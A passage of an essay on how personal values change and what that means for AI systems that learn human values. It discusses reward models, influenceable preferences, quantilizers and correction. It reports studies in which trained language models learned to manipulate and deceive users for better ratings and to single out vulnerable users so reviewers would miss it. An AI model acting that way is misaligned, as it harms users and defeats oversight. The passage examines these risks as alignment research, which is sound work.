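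Unlike a police recruit who just absorbs the conformity of those around him, the music student is aspiring, because she is trying to understand something. But a recruit to a violent sect may also feel that he is slowly coming to grasp something important, so although aspiration is a good way to acquire a value, it doesn't show that the value is worth acquiring.

### Six cases

The table applies each standard to a typical version of each of six changes. The column on wanting to want covers what the person wanted before the change, because people usually endorse their new values afterwards.

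| Change | Present self approves | Later self approves | Wanted to want it | Sound process | Weighing all selves | Aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing up | Often no | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Acquiring a taste for coffee | Usually doesn't mind | Yes | Often | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Opioid dependence | No | Often no | No | No | Usually no | No |
| Religious conversion | Often no | Yes | Sometimes | Depends on the methods | Depends on the weights | Sometimes |
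| A pill that ends a depressive's conviction that life is worthless | No | Yes | Perhaps | Unclear | Probably yes | No |
| Persuasion by a system built to persuade | Often no | Yes | Usually no | Usually no | Yes, if the new value is strong | No |

Coming to like coffee is easily acceptable because little depends on it. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) says that later approval doesn't single out one choice when people would be happy either way. This is harmless when the choice is between drinks. Opioid dependence does badly by every standard, except that a willing addict later approves of it.

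Growing up and machine persuasion can be hard to tell apart, because in both the earlier self may object and the later self will probably be pleased. They differ in how the change happens. A child meets many people who want different things from her, and tests what they tell her against her own experience. A persuasive system can push in one direction indefinitely, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments the number of claims mattered more than how many were accurate. If a system gave someone true information, argued both sides and left her to think, its influence would look much more like education.

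Conversion can be sudden or gradual. In the New Testament, Saul changes suddenly on the road to Damascus, while another person might attend services for years, hoping to understand what believers see. Only the second person is an aspirant. Conversion also raises the question of who benefits. The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that the chance of infinite happiness makes belief in God a good bet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chan replies that if faith turns the doubter into someone else, the happiness doesn't belong to the doubter. But by that reasoning a child has no selfish reason to look forward to adulthood, which is hard to believe.

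People may also say "he's not the same person" partly because they dislike the change. The encyclopedia cites experiments in which people treated moral character and personality as the most central parts of a self, and saw unwelcome changes as more drastic than welcome ones. A convert's old friends and his new congregation could therefore disagree about whether he is still himself even if they agree on all the facts.

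### The pill Charlie refuses

The depressive in the table is erratio's Charlie. His refusal to be cured has the same form as Gandhi's refusal of the murder pill, yet most people want Charlie to take his pill. One commenter on erratio's post argued that the comparison is poor because Gandhi has strong values about the outside world and Charlie doesn't. The murder pill would hurt other people, while Charlie's pill would mostly affect Charlie. But the commenter also thought that if the depression is central enough to who Charlie is, taking the pill amounts to suicide.

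A better reason for treating them differently is that we can ask whether a sound process produced the old value, as well as the new one. Charlie's illness probably gave him the conviction that life is worthless, and would probably have done so whatever his life was like. He didn't reach it by surveying a wide range of lives. Similarly, Vasanti's low expectations came from having few alternatives. An objection based on a value formed in such a way should count for less than one based on Gandhi's pacifism, which he has thought about and tested for decades.

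This reasoning is easy to abuse. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed political dissidents with mental illness, and anyone who wants to override another person's values can claim those values are a symptom. It seems safer to treat a value's history as a reason to offer help and argue than as a reason to force a change. Another commenter on the post said people have as much right to what looks like stupidity as they have to anything. That may be too strong for a suicidal patient, but it is a sensible default for everyone else.

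### A Roman who locked in his values

Locking in a value makes it impossible to change later. Suppose an ancient Roman had locked in all his values because he was afraid of becoming a worse man. No flatterer or cult could have changed them, but he could never have come to oppose slavery. He would have wrongly refused that change, perhaps because a world without slaves struck him as absurd or as the end of all decency.

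Our approval of abolition can't by itself establish that it was an improvement. People today approve of it partly because they grew up after it, so they are in the position of the later self who is glad of the change. If a cult had conquered Rome, its descendants would be glad of that too.

But enslaved people objected to their own enslavement without anyone first altering their values. A Roman could have learned a great deal by listening to them and imagining himself in their place, and neither would work as well to persuade someone to favour slavery. This is much better evidence that turning against slavery was right than the approval of people whose values resulted from that change.

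Roman slavery could also end without any particular slaveholder changing his mind, because slaveholders died and other people took their place. Locking in values becomes more dangerous if people live for ever or build institutions that carry out their wishes indefinitely. The term "value drift", meaning change that the earlier self wouldn't have endorsed, can hide this danger, because abolition counts as value drift by a Roman slaveholder's standards.

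### Undo buttons, trials and old selves

A person who doesn't trust her judgment either before or after a change can try to make the change reversible. This helps with mistakes she will notice, such as a drug that dulls her interest in her friends. It helps less if the change removes her wish to reverse it. A man who has stopped caring about his children won't choose to start caring again, so somebody else has to be able to reverse the change, or it has to end automatically.

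If a change in values ended automatically, a person could try it for a while, return to her original state, and then decide from a record of the trial whether to make the change permanent. How long the trial should last depends on what might go wrong. Suppose a reviewer notices any shift of five points or more. If one change causes a disastrous side effect of 30 points in the first week and another causes a drift of a tenth of a point every week, the reviewer would notice the first within a week but the second only after 50 weeks.

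| Safeguard | Sudden shift of 30 points | Drift of 0.1 points a week |
|---|---|---|
| One month's trial, reviewed at the end | Noticed after a month | Missed, at 0.4 points |
| Two years' trial, reviewed at the end | Noticed after two years of harm | Noticed, at about 10 points |
| Weekly review against the week before | Noticed within a week | Never noticed |
| Weekly review against the original | Noticed within a week | Noticed after 50 weeks |

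Short trials catch sudden mistakes before they do much damage, but detecting drift takes longer trials. Frequent reviews over a long period catch both, provided that the reviewer compares each version with the original rather than the last version that passed. If Gandhi took a pill each day that lowered his reluctance to murder by one point, a reviewer who compared him only with the Gandhi of the day before would miss the drift.

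Real people can do something similar. Monastic orders have novices live by the rule before they take vows, and couples often live together before they marry. But some trials change the person too much to count as trials. Someone who tries heroin for a month may no longer be able to decide properly whether to continue. It would also be wrong to adopt a child on a trial basis.

Paul's argument also limits what even a perfect reset could achieve. If the person forgets the trial and only reads the record, she is in the same position as the human whose vampire friends keep telling her how wonderful being a vampire is. If she remembers what the trial was like, she has the knowledge she lacked, but she is no longer quite the unaltered self who was supposed to judge. Her altered self may also have good reason to dread the reset, for example if she came to love someone during the trial and would lose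 that love when it ended.

She could instead keep an unaltered copy of her earlier self as a permanent reviewer, whom later versions must persuade before making any major change. The Roman's copy might eventually accept abolition. But this has the same weakness as the proposed debate between Armstrong's first and seventh versions, because the later self may be much cleverer. If the reviewer never gave way, the arrangement would effectively lock in the old values.

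Replacing the reviewer from time to time is a compromise that limits how fast values can change. If each reviewer tolerates a shift of five points and an approved successor takes over every year, values can move by up to 100 points in 20 years. If a successor takes over only every 20 years, they can move by up to five. The limit slows improvements as much as corruption, because the reviewer can't reliably tell them apart. A cautious person could save the strictest review for changes that would be hard to undo or would harm others, and let her tastes in coffee and music change freely. But delay can harm others too. If a Roman slave owner had been so cautious about changing his values that he insisted on a century of review before freeing anyone, his slaves would have died enslaved.

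## What does this mean for machines that learn human values?

A woman who checks each change in herself against her original values knows what those values were, but a machine learning her values has to infer them from what she does and says. It may also go on serving her for decades. Most methods for building such machines assume that she has a single set of values that doesn't change while the machine learns it.

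### Learning from choices, help and ratings

In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine looks for a reward function (a rule that scores each step of what happens) that would explain people's behaviour. If a commuter keeps skipping a crowded express for a train that takes ten minutes longer but has empty seats, the machine infers that she values a seat more than the ten minutes.

In an assistance game, the machine and the person share a goal, but only the person knows what it is. The machine finds out by watching her, asking questions and noticing when she stops it. Training on human feedback, the usual method for chatbots, uses a reward model that learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers.

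People make mistakes, so these methods need some allowance for error. A common one is called Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability that someone chooses an option *c* depend on the option's expected utility:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

The number β measures how reliably a person picks what is best for him. If tea is worth one point more to him than coffee, he chooses tea 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3. When β is 0, he chooses at random. The formula treats mistakes as random, but Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that real people repeat the same mistakes.

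They also object that most methods treat preferences as static and independent of other people and social norms. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes the same complaint about training on feedback. Developers set the training signal when they collect the ratings, so the finished model keeps optimising for the preferences recorded then, even as its users and the world change.

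A snapshot of someone's values is good enough for many purposes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people usually know how to weigh price against quality or time against comfort. Data from the Dutch panel also suggest that most adults' priorities would barely shift in a year or two if nobody was trying to change them. Relying on a snapshot is much more doubtful when a machine serves someone for decades or itself affects what she wants.

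### One act, two opposite values

A machine couldn't learn people's values just by watching them, even if those values never changed. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish what a person values from how badly he reasons.

The man whose sister has pneumonia gives her penicillin, which raises her chance of living from 30% to 90%. The obvious explanation is that he wants her to live and chose well, but he could also want her dead and always choose whatever serves his wishes worst. If her death has a utility of 1 and her survival 0, penicillin has an expected utility of 0.1 and doing nothing has 0.7, so a man who always picks the worst option by his own values would give her penicillin.

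We can't tell which reading is right by observing him more. If he learned that penicillin would kill her, he would throw it away, as both readings predict. At least two other readings also fit everything he does.

| What he values | How he chooses | What a machine serving those values would do |
|---|---|---|
| His sister's survival | Picks the best option | Save her |
| His sister's death | Picks the worst option | Let her die |
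| Nothing | Acts by reflex | Anything at all |
| Doing exactly what he does | Picks the best option | Leave him to it |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle column a planner. For any behaviour and any set of values, they show, some planner connects the two.

We can't find the right description here by choosing the simplest, as scientists often do when theories fit the evidence equally well. A programmer can turn the sensible reading into its opposite by putting a minus sign in front of the values and another in front of the planner, so the two descriptions are almost equally long. The last two rows of the table are probably simpler than the truth, because they leave out human error. A true account would have to describe every human bias and its size. For example, people offer different prices for the same goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and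 the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true account is more complex but haven't proved it, and any measure of simplicity depends somewhat on the programming language. Still, it's hard to see how a short program could capture facts like the one about chocolate.

They conclude that the machine needs some "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about what people are likely to value and what counts as reasoning well. People must already share many of these, since they often agree about who is being irrational. So machines may still be able to learn human values if somebody supplies these assumptions.

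A model trained on a lot of human writing has presumably learned that people rarely want their sisters dead. Cases where people disagree are harder. Many people would ruin a suit to save a drowning child but wouldn't donate the price of the suit to save a child abroad. A machine could treat this as a mistake and give the money away on their behalf, or it could conclude that they care less about distant children. Their behaviour fits both interpretations, and so would any later regret, since the regret might be a passing mood.

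### A system that gains by changing its user

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that people stay the same. In its model, a person's cognitive state includes their values, beliefs and moods. Each state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person from one state to another.

Their main example is Bob, who starts out with no interest in conspiracy theories. Every day an AI either leaves him alone or shows him some. If it shows him conspiracy theories, he is a conspiracy theorist the next day, and if it leaves him alone he goes back to normal. He would rate the AI's actions like this:

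| Bob's state that day | AI leaves him alone | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose developers train the AI to get the highest total rating, and Bob rates each day as he feels that day. The first conspiracy theory lowers the total by 100 points, but every later one adds 100.

| Length of training period | Total if the AI leaves him alone | Total if it shows him conspiracy theories every day |
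|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 | −100 |
| 2 days | 20 | 0 |
| 3 days | 30 | 100 |
| 10 days | 100 | 800 |

From the third day on, the system gains by converting Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The developers never asked for this, and Bob's ratings are all sincere. But with his original values, Bob would have scored those ten days at −1,000.

Carroll and colleagues use a second example to argue against simply discounting the conspiracy theorist's ratings. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates being nudged when she is tired, but once energised she is glad of it and wants more. Her ratings are exactly the same as Bob's. Most people would like the AI to leave Bob alone, and many would like it to nudge Diana, but no rule based only on the ratings can do both.

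The example depends on adding up the ratings of different selves as if they used the same scale. Ordinary Bob could express a strong objection with a rating of −10,000, but the conspiracy theorist could then raise his numbers too, and neither would have a reason to stop. Pettigrew's weighted average of past and future selves has the same problem, since a self with intense enough values outweighs all the others.

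### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers could give the AI. They differ mainly in which version of the person does the rating.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Effect on ordinary Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | Converts him | Pays the AI to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | Converts him | Ignores all his earlier objections |
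| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | Leaves him alone | Can lock in whatever he started with |
| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have become without the AI | Leaves him alone | Can't help him do better than that |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob at each step, provided the AI doesn't alter how he changes | Leaves him alone | Rules out a lot of useful help |
| Myopic reward | Bob now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Makes the AI less capable, and some harmful influence pays at once |
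| Privileged reward | One version of Bob, chosen by the designers | Depends on their choice | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every version of Bob the AI could bring about | Leaves him alone | Often permits nothing at all |

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) belongs with privileged reward, because it picks out one idealised version of people and serves that version. The last objective, unambiguous desirability (UD), lets the AI act only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as if the AI had done nothing. Among the plans that pass this test, the AI picks one that can't be made better for one version without making it worse for another.

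Five of the eight objectives reliably leave ordinary Bob alone, but they also leave Diana on the couch, because her case has the same numbers. Two of the five protect Bob only because he began as an ordinary person. If he had been a conspiracy theorist when the training started, an AI with the initial-reward objective would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he stopped believing them, it would convert him back.

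Serving someone's original wishes can also change him. Derek wants above all to be a poet, though he knows it wouldn't make him happy, and he never gets round to it. An AI that follows his original wishes pushes him into poetry. He then hates it, but the AI keeps encouraging him because it still goes by his earlier wish to write.

Developers could limit the AI's influence by training it to optimise over shorter periods. This works with Bob, because converting him brings no net gain in reward within two days. It fails with clickbait, which gets a click immediately but makes the user trust the site less later. A system that optimises only one step ahead ignores that later loss, so it will serve clickbait every time to a user who still trusts the site. YouTube tried training over longer periods partly to avoid this.

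All eight either give the AI a reason to influence people in ways they may not want, or are so cautious that doing nothing is often the best option. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no general formula avoids this trade-off, though they point out that people manage to help their friends acceptably without a formula.

The numbers are invented, and the examples show only that each objective can fail, not how often it would. The model also doesn't distinguish beliefs from values. If Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist because he believes false claims, designers could score the AI by what he would think if he knew the truth, and converting him would no longer raise its score. That would help a lot in practice, but it wouldn't help Derek, who had no false beliefs about poetry.

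Some experimental evidence suggests that training can produce this kind of influence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

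The users were simulated, so the experiment shows what behaviour training can produce, but not how often real people would fall for it. The targeting is still worrying because it makes the behaviour hard to catch. If 2% of users are vulnerable and a developer reads 50 random conversations, there is a 36% chance that none of them involves a vulnerable user. Among real users of Claude, Sharma and colleagues found that the riskier conversations got better ratings than average, so the incentive exists outside the simulation too.

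### Doing what people want when wants can change

Over decades, a very capable AI could change people far more than a few days of conspiracy theories would. If its goal is to give people whatever they value, it can influence what they value while its own goal stays the same, so Omohundro's argument that agents protect their goals is not reassuring. One supporter of value learning compares this arrangement to steering a self-driving car by a weathervane mounted on its front. The car's own movement turns the vane, so the vane can't be used to decide where to go.

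The designers would find it hard to specify the values people have when nobody has tampered with them. They could rule out terror, lies and addiction, which usually leave visible damage. But ordinary upbringing, schooling and fashion shape values too, and every childhood involves such influences, so none can serve as an untampered standard. The designers could instead ask what people would have valued if AI had never existed, but after a few decades they would have to guess at a history that never happened.

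Fixing a machine's values to those of the 2020s would repeat the Roman's mistake. People in the 2020s have also hardly thought about many of the choices that later technology will offer. Averaging values over a long period only slows the drift. Human nature, including the inherited fondness for children and sweet food, would be a steadier basis, at least until genetic engineering could change that too.

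Some people think this worry underestimates the AI, because a system clever enough to learn human values would notice the problem and, if it really served people, wouldn't just follow their latest wishes. That seems right, but the system would still need some way to decide which changes in people's values to respect. Another suggestion is to lock people's terminal values in place and let their instrumental values change as they learn more. This would work if people had a clear list of terminal values. But if Dewey and Allport are even partly right, the line between the two kinds moves during a person's life, and the choice of which values to lock would be fairly arbitrary.

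### Relying on a wide target

One response is to accept a rough copy of human values and hope that the basin around them is wide. This assumes that the basin tolerates large errors and that learning puts the machine inside it. One critic of the robust values hypothesis expects basins around most good outcomes but sees no reason for there to be only one. Two developers could then build acceptable systems that would lead to quite different futures.

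A wide basin would also make changes in a person's values less dangerous. If the values shift a little and stay within the acceptable range, serving the new ones is no disaster. But a system that scores better as its user becomes easier to please is still rewarded for changing the user's values, even past the edge of the basin. A wide basin is therefore enough only if people are hard to change or the objective doesn't reward changing them.

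### Optimising less hard

If values fail only under strong optimisation, designers could use less of it. A satisficer takes the first option that scores above some threshold. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the plans that human experts might propose, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a formal definition, from which a guarantee follows. Picking from the top fraction can't make any plan more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. So if a plan's cost is never negative,

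expected cost of quantilizing ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

Suppose a city wants a plan to reduce traffic, and one in 100,000 of the plans human planners propose would be a disaster. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1% of these plans has at most a one in 1,000 chance of choosing a disaster, even if every disastrous plan scores extremely well. A system that always takes the top-scoring plan might choose a disaster every time.

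| Share of plans it picks from | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| All of them | 1 in 100,000 |
| Top 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Top 0.001% | Certain |

The designers don't need to know which plans are bad. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. But the designers do need to know roughly how many plans are bad and how much risk to accept, and the paper leaves both questions open.

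The guarantee also covers only a single choice. A system that made 1,000 independent choices, each with a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, would have a 63% chance of at least one disaster. And the guarantee limits harm only relative to the base distribution. Human salespeople sometimes manipulate their customers, so a quantilizer that learned from them could do the same, up to 100 times as often if it picked from the top 1%.

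*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says quantilizers are unlikely to be worth using, because they limit the system's planning everywhere, even where strong optimisation would be harmless. That is a serious objection for a company with competitors. It is less convincing where the proxy's errors have heavy tails, because a wider search then finds worse options and a system that searched less would serve its users better. Mild optimisation assumes little about human values, only that typical human behaviour is mostly safe and that the proxy is a decent guide to it.

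### Values that nobody tries to exploit

Supporters of shard theory think it is a mistake to demand values that survive a determined search for situations in which they fail. A mother's sense that her son is doing well would surely fail such a test, because some possible situation would completely convince her that he is happy when he isn't. But she doesn't look for that situation. Her concern for him affects which plans occur to her, and it would make her reject "fool myself into thinking he's fine" if she thought of it. On this view, an AI could care about people in the same way, with an imperfect idea of their welfare whose flaws it never tries to exploit.

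This would be a good answer to Yudkowsky if developers could build such a system. It fits how people mostly behave, and it explains how someone with flawed and inconsistent values can still be a reliable parent. It only needs values to hold up in ordinary situations, which is a much weaker requirement than holding up everywhere.

The search for weaknesses may also come from somewhere else. Training searches for whatever earns reward, and in Williams and Carroll's experiments it found the vulnerable users even though no model had set out to hurt them. Advertisers, fraudsters and other AI systems may look for weaknesses too. *Embedded Agency* argues that a search through a large enough space is bound to turn up some options that work against the searcher, so an AI that solved hard problems by considering millions of plans might run into them by accident. Shard theory's answer depends on whether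 capable systems can avoid that kind of search, which is an open question.

### Following the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI should follow the norms of its role, as a good nurse or accountant does, rather than treat preferences as its target. They think the people it affects should negotiate those norms. They argue that training on feedback already works somewhat like this. Raters usually judge whether an answer meets a standard for good answers, such as being helpful, harmless or true, rather than say what they want for their own lives.

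A general assistant would have the role of a good assistant. It would admit that it doesn't fully know what its user wants. When a choice was hard, it would help her understand the options and let her decide. It would let her values grow without manipulating her, and refuse to help her hurt others.

Carroll and colleagues describe a case that tests this. Alice asks her AI to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. An AI that serves preferences has to decide which of hers to follow. A good assistant might remind her of what she said, ask whether she has changed her mind or is just hungry, and then order the burger if she insists. That seems sensible and doesn't require a theory of Alice's true values.

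But the role doesn't settle what happens when the assistant's ordinary helpfulness slowly changes her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say the assistant should support only "normatively acceptable" kinds of change, and people disagree about which those are. Norms also change, and AI systems that talk to millions of people will help change them. This response therefore assumes that people can agree on a role's norms more easily than on values, and that those norms are harder to shift than one person's preferences. Both assumptions are plausible for nurses, whose duties have a long history, but an assistant that talks to someone every day for thirty years has no such history.

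Developers already write rules of this kind. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, said in 2025 that the assistant must not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic rules out manipulation and asks the model to protect people's ability to think for themselves. These rules mostly cover the methods a model uses to influence people, so a model could obey them and still change what millions of people care about by giving honest arguments that all favour the same values.

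Giving a model a rule also doesn't guarantee that it will follow it. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude found few cases of harm, which is some evidence that Claude follows the rule, but their method would miss anyone whose values had really changed.

### Letting people say no

The remaining response is to let people correct the machine and to expect that it will need correcting. Uncertainty can give a machine a reason to allow correction. Suppose an assistant might book a holiday for a woman. It assigns a 60% chance that she would love the holiday, worth 10 to her, and a 40% chance that she would hate it, worth −20.

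| What the assistant does | Expected value to her |
|---|---|
| Books it without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Does nothing | 0 |
| Suggests it and lets her refuse | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |

If the assistant were 95% sure that she would love it, booking without asking would be worth 8.5 and letting her refuse 9.5. The advantage of asking shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident and disappears if the assistant is certain. It can also disappear if the assistant thinks she doesn't know what is good for her. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that a refusal never proves that she doesn't want the holiday, so a machine with the wrong assumptions about her reasoning could treat every refusal as another mistake.

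The calculation also assumes that her values stay fixed. If developers scored the assistant by how she rated the holiday afterwards, and it could talk her into loving any holiday, it would get 10 every time and she would never use her right to refuse.

Regular retraining has the same weakness. Carroll and colleagues point out that if developers ask Bob for his preferences again after the AI has converted him, he will ask for more conspiracy theories, and the new reward model will learn that preference. Correction therefore works only if the people doing it have kept enough of their old values to see what has gone wrong. The developers could compare Bob's current preferences with a record of his original ones, or ask his sister, who has never used the system, whether he has changed. But if everyone he knows uses it, they may all have changed in the same way and so see nothing odd about him.
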